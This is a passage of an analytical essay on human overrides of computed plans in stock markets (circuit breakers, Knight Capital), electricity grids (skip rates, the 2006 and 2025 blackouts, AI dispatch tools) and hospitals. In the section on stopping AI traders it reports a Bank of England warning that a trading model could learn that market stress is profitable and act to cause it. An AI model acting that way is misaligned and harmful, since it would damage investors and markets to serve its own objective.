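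The strength of the effect should depend on what a halt costs the people caught in it. Let *p* be the chance of a halt, *c* the loss from being unable to sell during it, and *g* the gain an investor expects from waiting for a better price. Selling at once is better when *pc* > *g*. If *g* is 0.5% of the investment and *c* is 3%, the investor sells once the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. If a halt costs only 1%, the investor waits until the chance is one in two. (The figures are invented, but a 15-minute pause should have a much lower *c* than one that lasts until tomorrow.)

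In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled how investors behave when they know the limit at which trading halts. In the model, prices swing more and trading surges as prices approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely. In an earlier draft of the paper, the researchers also found that the limit tends to lower share prices. They report that market data support the model's predictions.

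In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and halted it for the rest of the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

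The design made a rush particularly attractive. After the first pause, prices needed to fall only another two percentage points to shut the market until the next day. In the United States, a second pause requires another six points and can again be as short as 15 minutes. The Chinese version therefore combined a high *p* with a high *c*. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related pattern in a small group of shares that reached their price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of the market-wide limit. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests one limit can strengthen the pull of another.

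The American evidence is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive orders just before the halts of March 2020. The exchanges' working group argued that prices didn't seem drawn to 7% in particular, because on all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, to lows between 8% and just over 12% below the previous close. But a magnet effect would speed up the fall towards 7%, and prices could still go lower afterwards for other reasons. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls did appear to accelerate towards the limit, though it said it was difficult to work out what would have happened without one.

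The index fell by 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without triggering a halt, so the limit doesn't always pull a falling market down to it. With only four halts, three of them near the opening, the data can't rule out a weaker effect. In 2016 an SEC advisory committee suggested raising the first limit to 10% because of China's experience, but the SEC kept it at 7%. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) proposes basing the halt on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen. This reduces the side effects in the paper's model, which is weaker evidence than a trial in a real market.

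### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide halt is a poor remedy when the trouble comes from one firm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in unusual detail.

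The program was an order router, conventional software that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight was updating it for a new NYSE scheme. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched this function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer stopped once an order was filled.

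When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The fault also affected other investors. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

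When the market opened, senior employees at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding the limit didn't stop the router. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

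The technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and orders reaching those servers then activated the old function as well. If the router shared out orders evenly, the proportion reaching a faulty server rose from one in eight to all of them. The attempted repair added to the unwanted trading and very probably to the loss, but the SEC did not estimate how much of the $460 million it caused.

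The team tried to repair the router when it needed to stop it. A repair required knowing which code was at fault, while disconnecting the router required knowing only that far more orders were going out than had come in. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, a technician would have had to decide alone whether to cut off some of Knight's customers, and might well have preferred to keep looking for the bug.

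Knight had received a warning the year before. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders with nothing to stop them.

US rules require brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond the firm's financial limits. The European Union has gone further since 2018 by requiring firms that trade with algorithms to have a kill switch, which can cancel all their unfilled orders at once. A firm that disconnects may be left holding risky positions that it can no longer sell. Even so, the case for letting junior staff use a kill switch is stronger than the case for letting them halt an exchange, because the firm bears much of the cost of a false alarm and other traders can usually carry on.

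### What the trading floor adds

People in markets do more than stop trading. On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor because of Covid-19 and continued electronically, which let researchers study what the floor's human traders had contributed. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared the change in affected shares with the change in similar shares that the closure didn't affect. This helps separate the effect of the closure from that of the general panic that month, provided the panic affected both groups equally.

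Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and prices strayed further from their estimated true values. The UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* puts the increase in these pricing errors at 2–6%. The researchers, who also examined two partial reopenings, suggest that the floor is valuable because conversation in person passes on information that electronic trading doesn't, and because clients can give a broker some freedom over how and when to trade. Both advantages resemble the local knowledge of a signaller or a nurse, although the floor traders' information is about other people's intentions.

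*Vestigial Tails* reached the opposite conclusion about the closing auction, which sets the day's final prices and accounts for about 10% of trading. Floor brokers could submit and cancel orders later than everyone else, so other traders had incomplete information about the auction. The auction's quality improved when the floor closed. Both studies can be right, because a broker's freedom to act late may help the client and make the price less reliable for others. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* describes the overall research as mixed.

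Neither result helps much in deciding who should be able to halt trading. The floor brokers in these studies were mainly carrying out orders, and their judgement improved or worsened prices while the market was open. Manually reopening a halted share is closer to an override, but we can't use the floor's closure to isolate the value of doing so, because the last market-wide halt that month came five days before the floor closed.

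### Stopping AI traders

AI could make both kinds of stop harder to use. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A model that learned from past halts might also learn to sell just before one, which would strengthen the magnet effect without anyone intending it.

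An automatic check could easily have detected Knight's fault, because the router's output bore no sensible relation to its input. But an AI system that sells for a bad reason may send orders of normal size at normal prices. Staff would have to judge whether its strategy still made sense, perhaps within seconds, so its kill switch probably needs to trigger at preset limits on losses and positions as well as when a person presses it.

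US exchanges rehearse market-wide trading halts. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* announced an industry-wide test of levels 1 and 2 for Saturday 11 April 2026, and certain firms must take part in at least one such test a year. A rehearsal can confirm that messages arrive and trading stops, but it can't reproduce how people or AI systems trade when a real halt is close. It also doesn't test what happens if many firms use their kill switches in the same minute to protect themselves, which could remove most of the buyers from a market that is still open.

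## When should grid operators depart from the computed dispatch?

The power fed into a grid has to match the power drawn from it at every moment, so a grid can't pause as a stock exchange can. Engineers who reject part of a plan usually have to replace it. They can use a different power station or battery, or switch lines and equipment to reroute power. Switching is riskier because a poor decision can cut off millions of people, whereas a poor choice of power station usually wastes money.

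### Cheapest first, within limits

Companies that run British generators and large batteries sell most of their output in advance. An hour before delivery, they send their final plans to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, and NESO's control room corrects any mismatch between supply and demand. It mainly uses the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which the companies set prices for raising each unit's output (an offer) or lowering it (a bid). LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024), which NESO commissioned, explains that if every unit were infinitely flexible, the control room could accept the cheapest first. Engineers call this ranking by price the merit order.

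Power spreads over all the available lines according to their electrical properties, so engineers can't send it down a chosen line. They also have to leave room for failures. Under the N-1 rule, no single likely failure, such as the loss of a line or a generator, may set off a cascade of others or cut off a large amount of consumption. This is roughly the definition in *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators.

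Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), link a windy north to a southern city that needs 1,500 MW. Northern power costs £30 per megawatt-hour, and power from a gas plant in the city costs £90. Buying all the power in the north puts 750 MW on each line, well below its limit. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 1,500 MW, and its automatic protection will disconnect it too. The operator therefore buys only 1,000 MW in the north and the other 500 MW from the gas plant. This costs an extra £30,000 an hour, which looks like a mistake to someone who sees only the prices. (The figures are invented, and real lines can usually bear a short overload.)

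### What a skip measures

NESO publishes how often its control room "skips" a cheaper unit and uses a more expensive one instead. The skip rate is based on the cheapest set of available bids or offers that would have met the need in each five-minute period. It is the share of that set that the control room didn't use.

Suppose the control room needs another 100 MW. Two 40 MW batteries are available, one at £60 per megawatt-hour and the other at £70, along with 100 MW from a gas plant at £90. The cheapest choice is both batteries and 20 MW of gas. If the control room instead uses the first battery and 60 MW of gas, it skips 40 MW of the cheapest 100 MW, a skip rate of 40%. Counting only batteries, it skips 40 MW out of 80 MW, a rate of 50%. Over five minutes, this adds about £67 to the cost. If the second battery were priced at £89, the skip rates would be the same but the added cost would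 be about £3, so a high skip rate doesn't always mean a lot of wasted money.

The calculation leaves out units that the control room couldn't have used in time and choices the control room made to protect the network. In LCP Delta's results for 2023, the rate before any exclusions was 71% in one direction (bids or offers) and 81% in the other. After all the exclusions, it was about 50% in both.

The skip rate for batteries fell from an average of 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. Most of that improvement seems to have come before 2026. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, a NESO presentation by Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026), shows that the battery rate stayed roughly level from January, as the control room used more batteries but also had more cheap ones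 to choose from. Across all types of unit, the monthly rate was 38–43% in the first five months of 2025 and 29–31% in the same months of 2026.

A skip is not necessarily a human override. NESO's *Skip rates* lists the choices of NESO's own optimisation software among the possible causes NESO is investigating. A computer also calculates the benchmark only afterwards, so the engineer has no plan on screen to depart from at the time. The skip rate is still the best public record of substitutions on any of the networks considered so far, but the reasons for the skips are more informative than the rate itself.

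### Why engineers pass over cheaper units

One reason engineers depart from the computed dispatch is lack of time. LCP Delta notes that the control room's systems were designed around a small number of large power stations. Replacing 400 MW from one gas plant with 40 MW batteries takes ten instructions instead of one, so an engineer in a hurry has good reason to choose the gas plant. Engineers were authorized to use the batteries but often lacked the practical means. The workload is still heavy. Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, an average of between four and five a minute.

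In December 2023 NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, conventional optimisation software that chooses among batteries and small units and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, daily instructions to batteries rose more than fourteen-fold, and the volume of power more than five-fold. The number of batteries was also growing, so the software accounts for only part of the increase. But NESO considers better tools one of the main reasons for the lower skip rate. If so, engineers often skipped batteries earlier because they took effort to use, and may never have judged the gas plant to be the better choice.

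Engineers have sound reasons for other skips. A cheap unit may be on the wrong side of a bottleneck, or too slow to change its output. A battery may run out of charge before the need has passed, and until recently engineers had only limited information about this. A change to the grid's rules gave storage operators until 5 November 2026 to start telling NESO how much energy each unit can still deliver or absorb. The coordinator can then use a figure that engineers previously had to guess, which removes one reason to override it.

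An engineer may also keep a cheap battery in reserve for the evening. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* confirms that this still counts as a skip, even though it may save money over the whole day, because the measure treats each five-minute period separately. NESO now gives engineers a tool that tracks the skip rate in near real time and shows which units to use to keep it low. The tool should help engineers who have overlooked a battery, but it could also discourage them from making worthwhile skips, much as case managers at naviHealth had reason to stay close to a prediction.

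### When the cheapest choice costs more

Following the price order can cost more than departing from it. On a windy day, Scotland may produce more power than the lines to England can carry. If a Scottish battery is scheduled to discharge, NESO can pay its owner to keep it off. But the battery is still full, so the owner sells the same energy again for the next half-hour, and NESO has to pay again.

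Suppose it costs £10 per megawatt-hour to hold back the battery and £15 to turn down a wind farm, and the bottleneck lasts for four half-hours. Choosing the cheaper option each time costs £40 in total. Turning the wind farm down once, and letting the battery empty itself, costs £15. The engineer who does this has saved £25 and created a skip. (These prices are invented.)

Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that this repeated selling cost an extra £58.2 million to £97.9 million in 2025. NESO estimates that energy skips cost £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year. The two figures cover different decisions and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that following the price order can waste as much money as departing from it. NESO says its engineers sometimes pass over storage for this reason. Their decisions have been inconsistent, so it is hard for battery owners to know what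 to expect.

NESO's remedy would turn this override into a rule. One of its preferred short-term options is to turn down generators before storage whenever an area has more power than it can export. It consulted the industry on the shortlisted options until 26 November 2026. NESO also considered adding the cost of repeated selling to the prices that engineers see. That would be closer to the ideal, but NESO found that current technology can't predict the market's behaviour in real time. A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the bottleneck is about to clear. Battery owners also have a financial interest in the outcome, as they do in the skip rate, which NESO began to measure after they complained.

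### Setting a limit and letting the optimiser do the rest

Engineers can also intervene by replanning, which optimisation software makes practical. In the example with two lines, an engineer could respond to a plan to buy all 1,500 MW in the north by replacing some of the units by hand. With replanning, the engineer would instead limit the flow south to 1,000 MW and let the optimiser choose the units. This takes account of all the units, including those the engineer would have had no time to consider.

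Limits need checking as well. If a cautious engineer sets this one at 900 MW, the city has to buy another 100 MW of gas power, at an extra cost of £6,000 an hour. The ordinary skip rate may not show this, because it leaves out actions taken to protect the network. NESO has designed a separate measure of whether its engineers choose the cheapest units when they relieve overloaded lines. That measure wouldn't test the limit itself, so somebody would still have to check whether 900 MW was right.

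### Landesbergen, 4 November 2006

Switching grid equipment is riskier than choosing between power stations, and two European blackouts show why. In 2006 German engineers improvised without a computed plan, and in 2025 Spanish engineers followed an agreed procedure, so neither case was a local override of an AI plan.

The events leading to the 2006 blackout began when a shipyard on the river Ems planned to move a cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, to the North Sea. It asked E.ON Netz, which ran that part of the German grid, to switch off a high-voltage line across the river at 1 a.m. on 5 November. E.ON Netz consulted its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, which checked their own grids. The companies agreed to reduce power sales across the border while the line was off. The shipyard later asked to move the ship three hours earlier.

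| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 November, about 12:00 | The shipyard asks for the earlier time and E.ON Netz provisionally agrees |
| 4 November, 19:00 | E.ON Netz tells RWE and TenneT, too late to reduce the power sales |
| 21:38–21:39 | E.ON Netz switches off both circuits of the line over the Ems |
| 21:41 | RWE tells E.ON Netz of its 1,795-amp safety limit on the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf |
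| 22:05–22:07 | The load on that line rises by 100 MW and passes the limit |
| 22:08 | RWE asks E.ON Netz to act urgently |
| 22:10:11 | E.ON Netz joins two busbars at Landesbergen |
| 22:10:13 | The line to Wehrendorf disconnects automatically |
| 22:10:28 | The continental grid splits into three parts |

A busbar is a thick conductor in a substation to which several lines connect, and joining two busbars gives the current new paths. The engineers relied on experience, without running a calculation, and expected this to reduce the current on the overloaded line by about 80 amps. Later simulations showed that it raised the current by 67 amps. The protection at E.ON Netz's end of the line was also set to disconnect at 3,000 amps, but RWE's was set to 2,100, and E.ON Netz said its engineers hadn't known this. RWE said it had supplied the figure in 2003 and had mentioned its settings again by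 telephone that evening.

In the two-site model, a worker who knows the right direction can safely make a small change. The engineers at Landesbergen chose the wrong direction, so even a smaller change of the same kind would have done harm. Experience is unreliable for predicting the effect of a change in a network where each switch alters the flow on many lines, especially on a night when several lines are out of service.

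UCTE nevertheless concluded that joining the busbars did not cause the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. Once the line over the Ems was off, the failure of either of two other lines would have overloaded the line to Wehrendorf. E.ON Netz assumed that the N-1 rule would still hold and didn't run the calculation to check, before or after switching. Its control centre had no tool that ran such checks automatically. RWE ran the calculation and found its own grid secure, but left out failures in E.ON Netz's area, so nobody checked the two networks together.

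Changing the output of power stations would probably have been safer than switching, which was the action whose effects were hardest to predict. E.ON Netz had changed output in similar situations, once for the same shipyard. But German law and the company's procedures required engineers to try switching first, because it cost nothing. Between 21:40 and 22:07 they saw no urgent need to pay for other measures, and after that there was too little time.

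The best opportunity to intervene came earlier. UCTE found that the grid met its security standards until E.ON Netz switched off the line over the Ems. If E.ON Netz had refused the earlier time, or RWE and TenneT had withheld their agreement at about 21:30, the ship would have had to wait three hours. To refuse, they needed to know only that nobody had properly checked the new timing. (In North America, grid staff must follow a coordinator's instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, so the right to refuse is built into the rules there.)

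When the grid split, western Europe lost about 9,000 MW that had been flowing in from the east. Many small generators disconnected as well, and automatic load shedding cut off about 17,000 MW of demand to prevent a total collapse. More than 15 million households lost power. Some local distribution companies then reconnected their customers without knowing the state of the wider grid, which made it harder to restore. Wind farms in the north-east also reconnected automatically, although that area already had too much power. The grid operators had only a partial view of the network, and they rejoined its three parts after 38 minutes and several failed attempts. Yet UCTE credits the separate companies' automatic and manual actions with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. Those actions mostly followed plans drawn up beforehand.

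### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, calls the outage Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The report finds no single cause, and one contributing factor was a procedure that had worked as intended.

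Twice in the half-hour before the collapse, power and frequency on the grid began to swing, which can break up a network if the swings grow. Spanish and French engineers followed a protocol their companies had agreed. They reduced exports from Spain, reconnected lines to strengthen the grid and switched a direct-current link with France to a fixed flow, and the swings died down. But these measures also raised the voltage in Spain, because power lines tend to push the voltage up when they carry little power. The voltage remained within the permitted range.

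Engineers can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power (the part of the flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy). In Spain, staff connected these by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down, and at 12:32 about 58% of total reactor capacity was connected.

The voltage then rose quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more over the next two seconds. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and set off the next. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* notes that automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed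 for a shortage of generation and couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

It is hard to find a point at which an engineer should have overridden the protocol. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says the fixed-flow setting has been highly effective for many years. The company has its reputation to protect, but the expert panel agrees that the measures damped the swings. By 12:32 the voltage had settled within the normal range, so engineers had no obvious warning. pv magazine reports that they also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. An engineer who abandoned the protocol would have risked more swings to avoid a danger that the screens didn't show.

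The remaining reactors are a clearer case. The engineers had the authority and good reason to connect them, but had less than 80 seconds to notice, decide and switch between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of step. The panel recommends controlling reactors automatically. A reactor that connects itself when the local voltage passes a set level doesn't need AI or an instruction from the control room. But engineers would have to coordinate those levels beforehand, because too many reactors responding to the same rise could push the voltage too low.

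The engineers at Landesbergen acted quickly when they needed to run a calculation first, whereas the blackout in Spain required a response faster than people can act. Both problems are easier to solve before the emergency, by simulating likely remedies in the first case and setting automatic responses in the second.

### AI in the control room

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has gone furthest in letting an AI system act on its own. Its Optimizer predicts the gap between supply and demand, then buys the cheapest balancing energy to close it. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the tool at first only gave advice and that operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help operators use it more. It then made the tool fully automatic between January and May 2025, and operators now check the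 results regularly.

On the scale of levels, the Optimizer jumped from waiting for approval to acting first. Operators seldom used its advice, but that is only weak evidence that the advice was bad, as it was for the German dispatchers who had no time to telephone a signaller. Steiner, who works in Swissgrid's communications department, gives no figures on savings or errors and doesn't explain how an operator would stop or correct the system. Balancing energy is a sensible place to start because a computer already has the main facts, which are prices and forecasts, and a poor purchase usually just costs more.

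AI tools for switching have less freedom. TenneT's GridOptions, the advisory tool described earlier, proposes the same kind of action that failed at Landesbergen, but up to a day ahead and with the effects on other lines already calculated. An operator first checks which lines will be overloaded, and at what hours, if nobody acts, then compares several strategies and opens a substation drawing to see which switches to change. The operator can therefore reject one strategy in favor of another that the tool has also calculated, which is much safer than inventing one under pressure.

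Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. The operators completed the set tasks with little or no help and reported moderate trust in AI, about 69 out of 100. Three of them also rated the tool itself and found it very easy to use, with almost no workload, though the researchers had picked two of the three for their strong results in the first test. No test took place under stress or included a poor suggestion from the AI. The tests therefore show that operators can follow the tool's advice, but not whether they would notice when to reject it.

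Operators will need to notice some dangers themselves, because software for choosing switching actions doesn't yet cover them all. NESO found such software partly developed and in use at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but concluded that no product could yet handle overheating lines, voltage and stability together, automatically and accurately on a large scale. *GridOptions Tool Real-World Day-Ahead Congestion Management* (2024) lists among its keywords "DC load flow", a fast, simplified calculation that ignores changes in voltage. A check of that kind should have revealed the mistake at Landesbergen, where one line carried too much power, but it would have missed the rising voltage in Spain.

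An operator who knows about a voltage problem has good grounds to refuse a switching plan based on such a calculation, but telling the tool and getting a new plan would be better still. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* argues for this two-way exchange because tools such as GridOptions don't yet learn from the operator's reply. Until they do, TenneT could extend its tests by having the tool recommend a plan that relieves an overloaded line but pushes the voltage too high, and counting how many of the eight operators reject it.

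## When do clinicians' changes to a central schedule help patients?

In a hospital, a bad change to the central plan can harm a patient whom the person making it has never met. A nurse who stops a drip because it would hurt her patient takes nothing from anyone else, but if she moves that patient into the last free intensive care bed, someone else has to wait for one. Stopping the drip is a clinical override, which changes one patient's treatment. Moving the patient is a scheduling override, which changes who gets a bed, an operating room, a scan or a nurse.

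In the two-site model, δ is close to zero for a clinical override, so a clinician who is right about the patient should usually depart from the plan completely. Scheduling overrides are harder to judge. Suppose one monitored bed becomes free at noon and another at four, and the bed system gives the earlier one to a man on another ward. If a nurse takes it for her own patient, her patient waits four hours less and the man waits four hours more. The swap helps if waiting is more dangerous for her patient than for him, which is hard for her to judge because she hasn't seen him.

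Most evidence on scheduling overrides comes from queues and ranked lists in conventional software, or from dispatch centres run by human staff, not from AI systems.

### Radiologists who pick their next scan

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analyses 2.4 million scans that doctors read for a large radiology company. The company's central queue, which did not use AI, assigned scans to doctors at random, and doctors were supposed to read them in the order they arrived. According to Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage*, doctors broke that order more than 42% of the time. They grouped similar scans together, such as chest X-rays, or picked the ones they expected to finish soonest. Scans took 13% longer when doctors chose their own order.

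A tired doctor might both reorder scans and read them slowly, which would make reordering look worse than it is. Random assignment avoided this problem because chance decided whether a doctor's queue contained a quick scan or another of the same type. The researchers could therefore measure what happened when doctors reordered because of the scans in their queue.

The online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues contains estimates for each kind of reordering. The figures below are for a doctor new to the company and compare scans of the same type and size.

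| How the doctor came to the scan | Reading time |
|---|---|
| Next in the queue, and happened to be the same type as the last one | 1% shorter |
| Picked out of order, same type as the last one | 5% longer |
| Picked out of order, neither similar nor shortest | 8% longer |
| Picked out of order, expected to be the shortest | 14% longer |

Reading similar scans in a row saves a little time when it happens by chance, but doctors who arrange it themselves lose more time than they save, probably because it takes time to look through the queue and choose. Picking the shortest scan also added about 3% to the reading time of the next one.

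Experience reduces these losses only slowly. By the same estimates, a new doctor loses 8%, and a doctor who had already read 50,000 scans would still lose nearly 7%. Yet the experienced doctors reordered more often. Pearson's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading in order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised the company's annual profit by 3%.

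These are losses to the company. Patients could still gain, because reading a shorter scan first can reduce the average wait even if the doctor gets less done. Suppose a ten-minute scan is first in the queue and a two-minute scan is second. If the doctor reads them in order, the results are ready after 10 and 12 minutes, an average of 11. If the doctor reads the short one first and takes 14% longer over it, the results are ready after about 2.3 and 12.3 minutes, an average of 7.3.

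In a busy queue, however, the lost time delays everyone who comes later. If 42% of scans take 13% longer, total workload rises by about 5%. A doctor who was busy 90% of the time would then be busy about 95% of the time, and in the simplest queueing model the average wait would roughly double. The patient with the ten-minute scan may also have to wait while the doctor reads one short scan after another, even if that patient is the sicker of the two.

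The study measured speed, so reading a scan early because the patient was getting worse would also count as a loss. But some doctors seem to have worse reasons for reordering. Radiology Business describes research by Bernardo Quiroga and colleagues in which remote radiologists appeared to favour well-paid scans over more urgent ones. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), the resulting delays stop hospitals from clearing beds, so they can affect patients who never needed a scan. The researchers propose hiding the well-paid, less urgent scans until doctors have read the urgent ones. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern among emergency doctors, who chose easier patients when they were busy. This made them faster in the short term but worse in the long term.

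### When every hospital turns ambulances away

A crowded emergency department can ask the ambulance service to take patients elsewhere, a practice called diversion. The shift leader who makes the request knows how crowded the department is. Each request may be reasonable, but together the requests can leave every hospital worse off.

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion* (Deo and Gurvich, 2011) uses a mathematical model of two emergency departments to show how diversion can fail when each department chooses how crowded it must be before it asks for diversion. The ambulance service can grant a request only if the other department is still accepting patients. Suppose hospital A starts asking at 15 patients. Some of its ambulances go to hospital B, which fills up sooner. B protects itself by asking at 12, which sends more patients to A, so A lowers its limit. Eventually both hospitals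 ask for diversion all the time. The ambulance service can then grant neither request, so ambulances go where they would have gone without diversion, even when one hospital has empty beds and the other has a queue.

A planner who could send patients to either hospital would treat all the beds as one pool. The standard formula for the average wait is

*W* = *Cs*/(*n* − *a*)

where *n* is the number of beds, *a* is the average number that patients need at once, *s* is the average time a patient spends in a bed, and *C* is the chance that a new arrival has to wait. Suppose each hospital has ten beds, patients stay four hours, and demand is enough to fill nine beds on average. With separate queues, *C* is 0.67 and the average wait is about 2 hours 40 minutes. With one pool of 20 beds, *C* is 0.55 and the wait is about 1 hour 6 minutes. (The figures are invented, and the real gain would be smaller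 because nobody can redirect patients who arrive on foot.)

Deo and Gurvich also propose letting a department ask for diversion only when it has no free beds, which doesn't require a planner. Kellogg Insight's *When Hospitals Turn Away Ambulances* (2012) explains that in the model this rule recovers most of the benefit of pooling and shortens the expected wait at both hospitals. The rule stops departments from keeping beds empty for patients who might arrive later. But it relies on honest reports, and a department that wanted relief could describe an empty bed as unstaffed.

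Hospitals in California behaved much as the model predicts. Hsia, Sarkar and Shen examined 208 of them from 2005 to 2012 in *Is Inpatient Volume Or Emergency Department Crowding A Greater Driver* (2018). When the nearest emergency department diverted ambulances for less than six hours in a day, a hospital that was also diverting did so for 8% longer than usual. The increase was 23% when the neighbour diverted for six to twelve hours and 44% when it diverted for longer. The estimates account for the hospital's own patient numbers, but not for everything that could affect both hospitals at once, such as an outbreak that makes their patients sicker. The results are consistent with defensive diversion but don't prove it.

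Massachusetts took the override away by banning ambulance diversion in 2009. Becker's Hospital Review reports a study of nine Boston-area hospitals, where emergency departments saw 3.6% more patients after the ban but admitted patients spent 10.4 minutes less in them. *Does EMS diversion impact the number of ambulances that arrive* (Guyther, 2023) describes a trauma centre that received 84 ambulances a day in the year before diversion ended and 83 in the year after. If diversion had been protecting these hospitals, ending it should have made them more crowded. Los Angeles County still allows diversion, and its 68 hospitals were on diversion for an average of 18.3% of hours in 2024, 15.0% in 2025 and 22.0% in the early months of 2026, according to the county's *Hospital Diversion to 9-1-1 Traffic due to Emergency Department Saturation*.

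San Francisco tried central control in 2020, with people making the decisions. Ambulance crews with stable patients called a doctor and a paramedic supervisor, who could see how busy all 11 emergency departments were and chose a hospital. Crews with critically ill patients went straight to the nearest suitable hospital without calling. At first, crews who called could ignore the choice, but from July they had to follow it. In *Centralized Ambulance Destination Determination*, Bains, Breyre and colleagues counted surges, hours in which too many ambulances arrived at once. At the busiest hospital, surges fell from 1.43 a day to 0.77 while following the choice was optional, and to 0.33 once it was compulsory.

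This evidence against letting frontline staff substitute their own choice of destination is unusually direct, but it is weak because the comparison period was only 30 days at the start of the Covid-19 lockdown and some ambulance services often failed to call the centre. Total diversion across the city rose during the project, although it fell at the busiest hospital. The centre influenced the destination in only 17% of the calls with complete records, mainly because crews had usually asked for the hospital it would have chosen. A central planner may therefore need to change only a small share of local decisions to prevent most of the surges.

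### Kidneys that skip the national list

Organ allocation in the United States follows a stricter central plan than ambulance services do. For each donated organ, a national computer system uses published rules, not AI, to rank the matching patients by medical urgency, distance and other factors. One of 55 regional organ procurement organisations must then offer the organ to the patients' hospitals in that order.

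A surgeon who declines a kidney because it is wrong for a particular patient makes a clinical override, while a procurement organisation that skips down the list to offer the kidney to a hospital likely to accept it makes a scheduling override. The OPTN, the national transplant network, calls scheduling overrides "allocation out of sequence" and identifies them from the codes that staff enter when they bypass a patient.

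Such bypasses used to be rare. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) puts them at 2% of kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2020 and 16% in 2023. Yu's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) reports 22.6% for 2024, or 4,595 kidneys. For all organs, Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports 19% in 2024 and 15.2% in June 2025, but one month is too short to establish a trend. The true rates may also be higher. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* found that some bypasses aren't counted because staff record them under other codes.

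The case for bypassing the list is that organs deteriorate while staff work through it. Neergaard (2026) reports in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. Hospitals also vary in what they accept. Some surgeons have more experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or come from older, sicker donors, and one large study found a 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly patients received a kidney. Procurement staff who know which surgeon will take a difficult kidney can save it by calling that surgeon first.

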